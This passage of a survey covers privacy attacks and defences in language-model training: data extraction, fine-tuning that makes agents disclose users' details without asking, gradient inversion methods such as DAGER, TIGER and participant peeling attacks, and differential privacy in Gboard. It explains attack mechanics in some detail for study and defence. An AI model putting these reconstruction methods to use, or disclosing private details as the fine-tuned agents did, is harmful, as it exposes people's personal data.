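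OpenClaw-RL's written hints probably carry more risk than its scores. They resemble on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model that has seen a reference answer guides a student model on the student's own attempts. *Leaky Students* (2026) found that this kind of training leaves the student open to membership inference. Learning from a hint that contains Dana's street name is much closer to copying than learning from a score of −1.

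Training problems can be identified even when a model learns only from scores. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics problems that a program could check. Its method identified training problems from changes in how often a model solved a problem and how it wrote its answers. Given one training problem and one other problem, the method would pick the training problem about 80% of the time. It worked less well on problems the original model could already solve. It also needs the weights of both versions, or close substitutes, which customers of a closed commercial service don't have.

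The result also depends on what counts as a copy. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave open models only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models produced close copies of questions from their fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. Counting only nearly identical text would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they found. Their looser measure accepts a mathematics problem with some numbers changed, which is reasonable when the concern is that a competitor could reuse the data. It is less suited to details such as Dana's address, which has not leaked if the house number is wrong, though a close paraphrase of her medical history might be enough to identify her. The attack requires control over the markers, which closed services do not normally allow.

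Reinforcement learning can also make it easier to extract personal data that a model memorized earlier, even if the new training data contain none. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested models on the email addresses of employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails have long been public. They chose 200 addresses that nobody could work out from the employee's name and gave each model ten tries. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, recovered 31. After they trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,052 questions about facts such as the birthdays of little-known people, with no email addresses among them, it recovered 74.

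The same happened in two smaller models, where the number of leaked addresses rose from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 27. The models never produced any of the addresses that Zhang and Mireshghallah had made up for 100 fictional employees, so they were not simply inventing more addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused just as often as before, and a general knowledge test on the smallest model showed no steady decline, so a developer's usual checks could miss the change. The reported increases make the attack look somewhat stronger because they were measured at the point in training when each model leaked most.

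The Enron result applies to large models, and the largest had the biggest increase. But the Enron emails have circulated for two decades, and a private conversation that a model saw only once might be much harder to extract. Pappu and colleagues' low rates are more encouraging for companies that train on users' feedback, though they used fixed datasets. The maker of Grok Build collects new data and trains on it every few hours, and none of these experiments measured what builds up over many such cycles. Developers could limit each prompt's influence with differential privacy, which *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) adapts to reinforcement learning.

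### Disclosing information in the wrong setting

Fine-tuning can also harm people whose data were never in the training set, if it makes an agent worse at judging which details to share with whom. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can badly damage this judgement.

The researchers fine-tuned six models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Llama 3 8B) and gave them two tests. PrivacyLens has 493 scenarios in which an agent with access to tools and a user's details must choose whether to share something. CIMemories tests whether a model brings up facts from earlier sessions in contexts where they don't belong, and another language model judges the responses.

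For the main experiment, the team generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful answers. In one, the assistant searches whatever emails and files it can reach and uses what seems relevant, while in the other it asks the user first. Training on the first version reduced the PrivacyLens score by 70% on average, and by 98% for GPT-4o mini. These are relative changes, so a model that had chosen correctly in 90 out of 100 scenarios would get 27 right after a 70% drop. The CIMemories score dropped by 15% on average. Training on the cautious version changed the scores by less than 1.5%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drops.

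That experiment taught the models to use private information without asking, so it is perhaps not surprising that they also shared more of it. The results for ordinary datasets are more worrying, because nothing in the data was about access to files. The team trained the two "mini" models on four of them:

| Training data | Change in PrivacyLens score, GPT-4o mini | Change in PrivacyLens score, GPT-4.1 mini |
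|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | −24% | −20% |
| Customer support on Twitter | −17% | −19% |
| Programs with debugging statements | −20% | −19% |
| School mathematics problems | about −2% | about −2% |

Goel and colleagues blame data in which any available information is treated as free to use. The debugging statements print a program's internal variables, and the team suspects that the models generalized from this to disclosing people's details. Adding irrelevant user profiles to the emotional conversations made the drop larger, but more detailed profiles did not always increase it more. For GPT-4o mini, the drop was 24% without profiles, 33% with demographic details, and 28% when the profiles also included finances.

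Standard tests did not reveal the problem, so a company that ran only these tests before release would miss it. After training on the emotional or customer support conversations, the models' scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%. Their scores on common-sense questions held steady or improved.

Llama 3 8B computes each word in a series of steps called layers. The team also measured whether the model favoured withholding or disclosing the information at each layer. The original model began to favour withholding only in the late layers. The version trained on the proactive assistant never favoured withholding, and its final layers favoured disclosure.

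The researchers then compared the directions in which the two versions of the model represent the difference between a discreet and a leaky answer. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and −1 means they are opposite. For common-sense questions, the similarity stayed close to 1 in every layer. For privacy, it fell sharply in the late layers and reached −0.75 in the last. This fits the idea that training damaged something specific to privacy, but the result comes from 50 scenarios and one small model.

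The same measurements helped find harmful training examples. The worst were long personal accounts of feelings and experiences, which the assistant responded to with sympathy and affirmation. Removing the worst 10% of the emotional conversations reduced GPT-4o mini's drop from 24% to 15%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 20% to 11%. The effect seems to require changing the weights, because putting up to 256 examples of proactive behaviour into a model's context, without training on them, did no measurable harm.

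These results apply to commercial models more directly than the extraction rates do. Five of the six models are commercial products that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune, 3,000 examples were enough, and the leak requires no attacker or access to probabilities. Still, all five are older than GPT-5, and the team tested only supervised fine-tuning. A developer with millions of users would also mix many kinds of data, which may help. Replacing half of the proactive examples with cautious ones shrank GPT-4o mini's drop from 98% to 65%.

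Masking names would not prevent this kind of damage, since the debugging data contained no personal conversations. A pharmacy could remove every identifier from its support transcripts, fine-tune its agent on them, and still make the agent more likely to put Dana's diagnosis in the courier's delivery notes.

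## Recovering private text from shared model updates

An attacker who can only query a fine-tuned model can recover only what its weights have retained. In federated learning, the server also receives each participant's model update, which depends much more directly on the training messages. If Dana's pharmacy trains on her message and sends the update, whoever runs the server may be able to reconstruct the message word for word. Researchers call this gradient inversion.

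### How an update reveals words

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Much of a layer's work consists of multiplying each token's vector, x, by a table of weights, W. Training also computes an error vector, δ, for each token, which records how a small change in each of the layer's outputs would affect the model's error. The gradient for W adds up one term for every token in the batch, which is the group of texts the model processes together:

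gradient = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ

xᵀ is the vector written as a row, so δxᵀ is a table in which every row is a multiple of x. Each row of the gradient is therefore a mixture of the tokens' vectors. The proportions are unknown, but the server can compute the span of the rows, which is the set of all vectors that can be made by mixing them. The tokens' own vectors are in the span if their error vectors are different enough.

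Suppose each vector has only four numbers, and the pharmacy trains on two tokens, "epilepsy" (1, 0, 2, 1) and "Milbrook" (0, 1, 1, 3). If their error vectors are (2, −1, 1, 3) and (1, 1, 1, −1), the four rows of the gradient are:

- (2, 1, 5, 5)
- (−1, 1, −1, 2)
- (1, 1, 3, 4)
- (3, −1, 5, 0)

Neither token's vector appears among them. But if the numbers in a row are a, b, c and d, then c = 2a + b and d = a + 3b in every row, and the server can derive both rules from any two rows. It also knows the vector of every token in the vocabulary, because it has the model. It can therefore test them all:

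| Token | Vector | Last two numbers the rules require | In the span? |
|---|---|---|---|
| epilepsy | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 2, 1 | yes |
| Milbrook | (0, 1, 1, 3) | 1, 3 | yes |
| asthma | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 3, 4 | no |
| Chicago | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 5, 5 | no |
| parcel | (0, 2, 1, 1) | 2, 6 | no |

A wrong token could pass by coincidence, but this is extremely unlikely in a real model, whose vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

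The test gets weaker as the batch grows. A third token would leave only one rule, and a fourth would normally leave none, because mixtures of four independent vectors can produce any list of four numbers. Every token in the vocabulary would then pass. The test therefore works only if the batch has fewer tokens than the layer's dimension, which is how many numbers each input vector contains. The dimension is 768 for GPT-2 and 4,096 for the larger GPT-J-6B, so larger models can leak more text per update. If the pharmacy's messages average 60 tokens, a batch of 12 messages is below the limit for GPT-2, and a batch of 68 is below it for GPT-J-6B.

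Repetition matters much less here than for memorization, because even a street name that occurs once in the batch contributes its own term to the gradient.

### From words to whole texts

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) turned this test into a complete attack. The server first uses the gradient of an early layer to find which tokens occur at each position. It then uses the next layer to put them in order. In models like GPT-2, a token's vector at that layer depends only on the token and those before it, so the server can build each text from the beginning. At each step, it tries every possible next token and keeps those whose vectors pass the test. The attack recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly from GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT.

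Most of these papers measure success with ROUGE scores, which run from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words or tokens the original and the reconstruction share, ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence that both contain in the same order. A reconstruction of a medical note can score 80 whether or not it includes the patient's name.

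BERT is harder to attack because it reads text in both directions, so each token's vector depends on all the others. An older approach avoids this problem by starting with random text, computing its gradient, and adjusting the text until the gradient matches the one the participant sent. This works well for images, whose pixels can change gradually, but it is harder with text because one word cannot change gradually into another. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes GRAB, an attack that alternates between adjusting the tokens' vectors and rearranging the resulting words. It recovered up to 92.9% of the text under the conditions that earlier papers had used.

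Feng and colleagues also tested GRAB under more realistic conditions, in which the participant froze the model's table of token vectors and used dropout, the common technique of randomly switching off parts of the model during training. GRAB estimates which parts were off. With sentences of five to nine words, its ROUGE-1 score was 88 for a single sentence, 55 for a batch of 32 and 40 for a batch of 128. The ROUGE-2 score for the largest batch was only 14, so the attacker would mostly get scattered words.

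Long texts are harder to recover because their gradients overlap more. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate texts, then looks for the small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. In attacks on GPT-J-6B with batches of 16 film reviews, each up to 512 tokens long, SOMP scored 76 and DAGER scored 32. On another model, Qwen3-8B, SOMP scored 73 to 84 with the same batch size on reviews in German, Chinese, Italian and French. The paper labels some identical scores as ROUGE-L in one table and ROUGE-2 in another, which makes its results harder to compare with other work.

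DAGER also fails if the gradient is slightly inaccurate, because the right tokens no longer pass its exact test. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test with a measure of distance from the span. The attack starts from a random vector and gradually moves it closer to the span, using 15 layers at once, then picks the most similar token. With Gemma 3 4B and passages of 16 tokens, it had a ROUGE-1 score of 99 for one passage and 92 for a batch of eight. Storing the gradients at a lower numerical precision, as many systems do to save space, reduced TIGER's score for four passages from 99 to 95, while DAGER's fell to zero. TIGER has only been tried on small batches, with at most 256 tokens in total.

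### Add-ons and longer local training

In most of these experiments, the participant trained the model's own weights and sent the gradient after a single step. Real participants often train a small set of added weights instead, and take many steps before sending an update.

The usual add-on is LoRA, the product of two thin tables, B and A. If A has only eight rows, so does its gradient, which then contains at most eight different mixtures of the tokens' vectors. With more than eight tokens, these mixtures cover only part of the span, so the test rejects the right tokens along with the wrong ones. The gradient of B can be tested too, but it contains only compressed versions of the tokens' vectors, with eight numbers each, so nearly every token passes. Dana's message alone is long enough to make both tests fail.

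Petrov and colleagues report that their attack works with LoRA, but this limit still applies. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) avoids the limit by assuming a malicious server, which sends participants a model and add-on that it has tampered with. The tampering makes the gradients store the text in a form that the server can read directly. A participant could detect a changed base model by comparing it with the public release, but the add-on might be harder to check because it has no public version.

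Other add-ons can leak private text to a server that follows the rules. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied small trainable modules inserted between a model's layers, including one directly after the table of token vectors. They recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly, with models as large as Qwen2.5-7B. Their attack does not directly apply to other types of add-on. LoRA therefore seems to offer some protection against a server that follows the rules but inspects the updates it receives. However, this seems to be only because LoRA's updates are small, and a better attack might overcome that protection.

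Taking several local steps offers less protection. The update is then the total change in the weights, which differs from a single gradient because the weights change between steps. If they change only a little, the update still resembles a mixture of the same vectors. In Li and Li's tests with GPT-2, SOMP still scored 96 on ROUGE-1 after the participant had made 20 passes through its data.

All four attacks below assume that the server knows the model's weights and sees one participant's complete update.

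| Attack | What else the server must know | Works with LoRA? | Works after several local steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER | nothing about the texts | yes, with fewer tokens than the add-on's width | yes |
| GRAB | the dropout settings and the length of the longest text | not tested | not tested |
| SOMP | the number of texts | not tested | yes |
| TIGER | the number of texts and their lengths | not tested | not tested |

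### Hiding individual updates from the server

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any single participant's update. Suppose three pharmacies, A, B and C, hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

| Pharmacy | Its number | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +3 (shared with B), +4 (shared with C) | 12 |
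| B | 7 | −3 (shared with A), +2 (shared with C) | 6 |
| C | 9 | −4 (shared with A), −2 (shared with B) | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The server receives 12, 6 and 3. The masks cancel when it adds these numbers, so it learns that the total is 21 but not how much each pharmacy holds. In a real system, each pharmacy masks every number in its update. The masks come from a huge range, and the arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so a masked number on its own reveals nothing. Bonawitz and colleagues (2017) designed a practical version that also works when some participants disconnect before the round ends, which would otherwise leave masks that do not cancel.

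The total still reveals some information about the individual numbers. Pharmacy A can subtract its own 5 and learn that B's and C's numbers add up to 16. If A and B work together, they can calculate C's number exactly.

Gradients add up in the same way, so the total of forty pharmacies' gradients is the gradient of one large batch of all their messages. Feng and colleagues ran GRAB against one participant and against a group of five, and got similar results when the total batch size was the same. Secure aggregation therefore protects the pharmacies from gradient inversion mainly by making the batch larger.

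### An attack by another participant

Until recently, this seemed enough to prevent the recovery of complete sentences. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary participant can sometimes recover other participants' text from the combined update.

Every participant receives the model before and after each round. Dividing the difference between the two sets of weights by the size of the training step gives the average gradient. An attacker who is a participant can subtract its own contribution, as pharmacy A did above, to get the combined gradient of everyone else without breaking the protocol's rules.

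The attacker first works out which tokens the others used. In many models, the gradient for the table of input vectors is nonzero only in the rows for tokens that occurred in the text. The attacker combines these tokens into candidate sentences, using the model to favour fluent ones, then calculates the gradient each candidate would have produced. A candidate is accepted only if its gradient appears in the combined gradient in a consistent proportion.

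The last step, called peeling, lets the attack handle large batches. The attacker subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences, which makes fainter traces of other sentences easier to detect, and then starts again. In one test, four participants each contributed 32 sentences from film reviews. The attack found 51 of the 128 sentences in its first pass and 49 more in the next seven, and accepted no wrong ones. The sentences had up to 2,048 tokens in total, while the model, Pythia-160M, has a dimension of only 768.

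DAGER and SOMP recovered no complete sentences in the same experiments. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DAGER, because a sentence counted only if its last token was right, and the gradients DAGER uses contain no information about that token. But the new attack also had better scores for partial recovery in almost all settings.

The attack worked on private emails as well as film reviews. From a single update based on 128 passages from the Enron emails, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered a street address, phone numbers and a mention of a doctor's appointment. Because the attack starts from an average across participants, it doesn't reveal which participant a sentence came from, although the sentence itself may contain a name.

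The attack works less well on large batches and long texts. It recovered 41% to 43% of the text from a batch of 512 short sentences, and almost nothing from the largest batches. It recovered all 32 Enron passages when they had up to 48 tokens, but far fewer at 96 tokens, where a third of the passages it accepted were wrong.

The full version also needs a model that runs two steps of each layer in parallel, as Pythia and GPT-J do. Most popular open models run them one after the other. A reduced version of the attack recovered only 7 of 32 short sentences from Mistral 7B, one such model. On GPT-2, it accepted 57 sentences as recovered text across several tests, and 38 were correct. All these experiments trained the model's full weights, so they don't show whether a participant could do the same with LoRA.

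Shrikanth and colleagues do not test secure aggregation, but it would not remove the information their attack uses, because it hides only the individual updates and the attack starts from their total. The server operator also has the total and could run the same attack. Real systems round the numbers before masking them, which might interfere with such a precise method, but rounding alone is not a dependable safeguard. A pharmacy that uses only secure aggregation therefore depends on the other participants to contribute enough text to hide its own.

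### Other defences

Larger batches made every attack less effective, but a small pharmacy may have only ten new messages in a round. Secure aggregation helps here because the server can no longer examine the update from those ten messages separately. Combining larger batches with secure aggregation works better than using either alone.

Clipping, which scales an update down if its numbers are too large overall, does little by itself to protect the text. If the pharmacy in the toy example halved every number in its gradient, the server could still derive the same two rules and identify the same tokens. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of 128 sentences with or without clipping.

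Adding random noise to the gradient is more effective, but the result depends heavily on the attack. Noise reduced the participant attack to zero at every level tested. The table shows TIGER's ROUGE-1 scores for 16-token passages on Gemma 3 4B, where the noise level is the standard deviation of the random number added to each value:

| Noise level | 1 passage | 4 passages | 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
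| None | 98.8 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored zero in every row with noise, so anyone who had tested only DAGER would have concluded that the smallest amount was enough.

The noise in these tests barely affected the model's usefulness. Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on a set of invented facts, and its answers to multiple-choice questions got noticeably worse only when the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level at which they tried the attack. Some level of noise may therefore stop TIGER and leave the model useful, at least for this task.

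The results for BERT are less encouraging. In tests by Feng and colleagues, GRAB still recovered substantial text at almost all noise levels, even though noise reduced BERT's usefulness score from 0.77 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Even the strongest noise corresponded to an epsilon of about 2.4 million, a limit so loose that it guarantees practically no privacy. A meaningful guarantee requires noise calibrated to the most that one person's data can change the update.

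Participants can also send fewer values, for example by setting the smallest ones to zero. This stopped several older attacks, but GRAB detects which values are missing and compares only the rest. When the participant removed 99% of the values, GRAB's ROUGE-1 score for single sentences was still 86, while the model's usefulness had dropped to 0.45. Chen and colleagues also found that removing values protected participants less than adding noise did, but they considered the noise too damaging to the model for practical use. Some systems exchange written skills instead of gradients, which prevents gradient inversion, but the skills themselves can still leak private data.

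Two other measures have few drawbacks. The first is to freeze the table of token vectors, so that the participant sends no gradient for it. The participant attack would then have no list of tokens to work from, although Shrikanth and colleagues did not test this, and GRAB works without that list. The second is for the server to use FedAdam, a method of combining updates that rescales each value separately. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack recovered nothing when they tested it against FedAdam, but they warn that an attacker who took the rescaling into account might still succeed.

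### Who could carry out these attacks

Without secure aggregation, anyone with access to the server, whether the operator, a dishonest employee or a hacker, has most of what they need to recover private text. An attacker who also alters the model can extract more, but risks discovery if participants check what they receive.

An attacker who is a participant has less information, but joining may be easy. The forty pharmacies could vet each other and sign contracts, but a service that trains on millions of people's phones cannot know who owns them all. However, such a service can combine many more updates in each round, which makes an attack by a participant much harder.

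The attacks can run on a single, commonly available graphics processor. Shrikanth and colleagues used a data-centre model, which took about a minute or less for 32 short sentences and between 11 and 19 minutes for 64 longer ones. Li and Li used a consumer graphics card to attack GPT-2, which took 11 to 22 minutes for 16 film reviews.

The researchers tested their attacks on public datasets, mostly of short sentences, and on models with at most about 8 billion weights. None of them attacked a deployed system. Some of the methods also favour fluent sentences, so they might do worse on Orla Fennimore's locker code than on an ordinary complaint.

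But a server operator that keeps old updates can try again after training ends, whenever a better method appears, as TIGER did two years after DAGER. The pharmacy can't add noise to those updates because it has already sent them.

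## Gboard and training with a mathematical limit on leakage

Differential privacy adds noise during training, scaled to the most that one person's data could change the result, so its limit on leakage holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Google has used it for years to train Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones, and has published the details.

Gboard uses small language models on the phone to suggest the next word, complete phrases and correct typing mistakes. Google improves these models with what people type, which can include addresses, gossip and medical complaints. Since 2017, Gboard has used federated learning, which keeps text on the phone, but a model can still memorize that text. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, announced the first Gboard model with a formal limit on memorization, which served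 Spanish speakers in Spain.

### What the formula promises

Imagine that Google trains a model twice, once with Dana's phone and once without it. Because training includes random noise, each run could produce many different models, some more probable than others. Differential privacy requires the two sets of probabilities to be close. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

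Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Ignoring δ (delta), this means Dana's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. Since D and D′ can swap places, her data also cannot make a result less likely by more than that factor. Delta is a small allowance for exceptions, and it must be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. Otherwise, a method that published one random person's messages in full could satisfy the formula. Google uses a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

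Suppose delta is zero and an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Dana took part. After studying the model, the observer can raise that probability to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The formula also limits extraction. A model that never saw Orla Fennimore's data has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing her random four-digit locker code on one try, and training on her data can multiply that chance by at most e^ε.

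| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest confidence that Dana took part | Highest chance of guessing Orla's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 30% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | no limit |

At an epsilon of 8, then, the formula alone guarantees little protection for someone the observer already suspects. It still protects people whom nobody has singled out, because an observer who starts with a one-in-a-million suspicion can become at most 0.3% confident.

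*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two useful properties of differential privacy. First, people can question the finished model, copy it or train another model on its answers, and nothing they do will weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the private data. Second, the privacy loss adds up when a developer uses the same data repeatedly, a property called composition.

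### Clipping, noise and accounting

In each round of training, a phone calculates its update, Δ, and clips it if its length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is above a fixed limit, C:

Δ′ = Δ × min(1, C / length of Δ)

With a limit of 5, an update of (6, 8), which has length 10, is scaled down to (3, 4), while an update of (0.3, 0.4) doesn't change. Clipping alone did little against gradient inversion, but here it limits how much any phone can contribute, which determines how much noise the server needs to hide that contribution.

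The server adds up the clipped updates and adds a random number to every value in the total. These numbers come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of z × C, where z is the noise multiplier and C is the clipping limit. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a multiplier of 7, so with a clipping limit of 5, the standard deviation is 35. If 3,000 of the 6,500 phones in a round each push a certain weight up by 0.1 because their owners have started using a new word, the total rises by 300, which stands out clearly from the noise. Dana's street name is on one phone, which can raise the total by at most 5, too little to stand out.

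Using more phones in each round can therefore strengthen privacy without making the model worse. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The noise per phone was the same, and the models trained with more phones were about equally good or slightly better. But the larger rounds used 13 times as much total noise to hide each phone's contribution.

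The last step is to add up the privacy loss across rounds. A phone may contribute to several of the thousands of rounds, and reveals a little more each time. The simplest method is to add the epsilons, so four rounds at 0.5 each give a total of at most 2. Over many rounds this overstates the loss, because the random noise is unlikely to help an observer every time. Google instead uses a related unit, ρ (rho), which gives a tighter total. If the noise is independent in each round, each contribution adds 1/(2z²) to ρ, or about 0.01 when z is 7. Software then converts the total to an epsilon. In Xu and colleagues' models, a ρ of 0.25 corresponded to an epsilon of 4.49, and a ρ of 1.86 to an epsilon of 13.69.

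### Protecting one message or everything a person wrote

A developer can apply the formula to one training example or to everything that one user contributed. Protecting single examples requires less noise but gives less protection to people who write a lot. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) counted the emails per sender in a training set of Enron emails. The median sender had 2, and the most prolific had 5,049.

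If training protects each email with an epsilon of 1, the simplest bound for a person with k emails is an epsilon of k. By that bound, the median sender has an epsilon of 2, but the heaviest has an epsilon of 5,049, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection. Researchers have found tighter bounds for DP-SGD, the standard private training method, but heavy users still get weaker protection. This matters for AI agents because someone who uses one at work all day may mention the same client or address in hundreds of requests.

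Gboard's limit on leakage applies to all the data on a device taken together. Each phone turns all the text it uses in a round into a single update and clips it, which limits its size, so a person who types ten thousand messages can have no more influence than one who types ten. A timer also limits how often a phone can contribute, from once a day in the first deployment to once every six days in some later ones. Someone with two phones gets weaker protection because each phone counts separately.

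### Why Gboard uses DP-FTRL

DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) clips each contribution and adds fresh noise at every step. It relies on choosing each batch at random to get a good privacy guarantee with little noise. An observer then doesn't know whether a batch included Dana's data, which itself gives her some protection. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, explain that the noise can shrink in proportion to the share of the data in each batch. If Google could choose 6,500 phones at random from 4.2 million, it would need about 650 times less noise per step.

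But Google can't choose phones this way. A phone takes part only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, so the available phones vary with the time of day and people's habits. Google had used a method related to DP-SGD in Gboard since 2020 and could test the models for memorization, but it could not give a meaningful formal guarantee.

Kairouz and colleagues' alternative, DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), needs no random selection. Because a model's weights depend on the sum of all updates so far, DP-FTRL can tolerate very noisy individual updates as long as their running total is fairly accurate.

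Suppose training has eight rounds, and the server adds noise to the sum for each round, each pair of rounds, each half and the whole. It can then calculate the total after round 7 from three of these noisy sums, for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7. That total contains three portions of noise, instead of the seven it would have if the server added fresh noise every round. But each contribution now appears in four sums, which increases its privacy loss. The trade-off is much better over 2,000 rounds, where a total contains at most 10 portions of noise instead of up to 2,000, and each contribution appears in at most 12 sums. For the same noise in the total, the privacy loss from a single contribution, measured by ρ, is about 17 times lower than with DP-SGD without random selection.

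In effect, DP-FTRL subtracts some of the noise from one round in a later round. Newer versions calculate the best pattern of noise for the expected length of training. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that this change alone cut the epsilon of the Spanish model from 5.37 to 3.42. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) introduces a version called BLT that uses less memory and works better when Google misjudges how often phones will take part.

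### Google's published guarantees

Google has reported the following guarantees for Gboard, all with a delta of 10⁻¹⁰ except the last, which it gives only in ρ.

| Date | Models | Phones per round | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Spanish in Spain | 6,500 | 8.9 |
| 2023 | more than 20 | 6,500 | 4.49 to 13.69 |
| February 2024 | more than 30 | usually 6,500 | 0.994 to 13.69 |
| September 2026 | English, on a new system | 6,500 | roughly 4 (ρ = 0.215) |

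Xu and Zhang (2025) reported in *Synthetic and federated* that by July 2025, every Gboard language model trained on user data had a mathematical guarantee limiting leakage. In the 2024 group, the models for Brazil and Latin America had the lowest epsilon. Training the Brazilian model used more than 12,000 phones per round, and each phone could contribute at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

Users are harder to protect in countries with fewer phones. Google estimates that 16.6 million phones were available for Brazilian Portuguese but only 830,000 for the Portuguese of Portugal. With BLT, McMahan and colleagues reached an epsilon of 1.25 in Brazil and 10.19 in Portugal. Doubling the number of phones per round lowered Portugal's epsilon to 8.19, but each phone then had to take part more often.

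The noise seems to have harmed Gboard's suggestions very little. Xu and colleagues tested the private models on live users against the models already in use. In US English, where the earlier model was a neural network without differential privacy, people picked the new model's suggestions 0.39% less often, but its predictions were 0.11% more accurate. In Brazil both measures rose slightly. German users picked suggestions 8.3% more often, but the new model replaced a much simpler one that counted word sequences. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of noise, because Google did not compare identical models trained with and without it.

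The guarantee covers the finished model and every intermediate version that the phones receive, so it limits what another participant can learn by comparing versions, which secure aggregation does not. It does not cover information that leaks when Google adjusts the training settings or picks the final version, or the public web text that the models learn from first. It also applies to only one training run, so if Dana's phone contributes to a new model every year, her total privacy loss grows each time.

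Until recently, users also had to trust Google to add the noise. Secure aggregation, which Google used for two of the early models, slowed training and provided no proof of what the server did with the total.

### Letting outsiders check the server

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor. It keeps a program and its data hidden even from whoever runs the machine, and it can prove which program is running. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how Google now trains Gboard models this way:

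1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, along with digital fingerprints of the software that will run it.
2. A phone checks that the program is in the log, encrypts its training text and uploads it. The encryption ties the text to that program.
3. The processor signs a statement of exactly what software it has loaded. A key service, which itself runs in TEEs, checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the software matches.
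4. The program clips, adds noise and trains inside the TEE. Only the protected results come out.

The key service also records how far training has got. Otherwise the operator could rerun a round many times with fresh noise and average the results, which would gradually cancel the noise.

Outsiders can read the program to check that it adds the promised noise, without owning a participating phone. InfoQ (2025) reported that Google had already made server software inspectable for another Gboard task, finding new words in more than 900 languages. The newer system also lets Google train models.

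Google broadened its definition of federated learning in 2024 and still uses the term for this system, although the text now leaves the phone in encrypted form. Because all the uploads are in one place, the server can spread each phone's contributions evenly. In one English model, no phone contributed more than three times in 5,000 rounds, compared with up to eight in the old system. The new system also reaches more people. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

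Daly and colleagues then tested a new English model on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The new model had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing one. By Google's earlier conversions, those values correspond to epsilons of roughly 4 and 7.5. Typing speed and the share of words people corrected stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

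All of this depends on the hardware, and current TEEs have known weaknesses. An operator might infer something about the hidden data by watching how a program uses memory. Breaking a TEE would also be more serious than a break in the old system, because the server now holds the typed text itself instead of only updates. The decryption keys expire after a set time, which limits how long the text is at risk, but Google describes this as a best-effort measure.

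### From keyboards to large language models

The largest model that Google has trained on this system has 10 million weights, while the Qwen2.5-7B model in the fine-tuning experiments has about 700 times as many. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) found that larger models kept more of their accuracy when they had already learned from public text, even though training adds noise to every weight it changes. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, their private model scored 87.8% with an epsilon of 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy.

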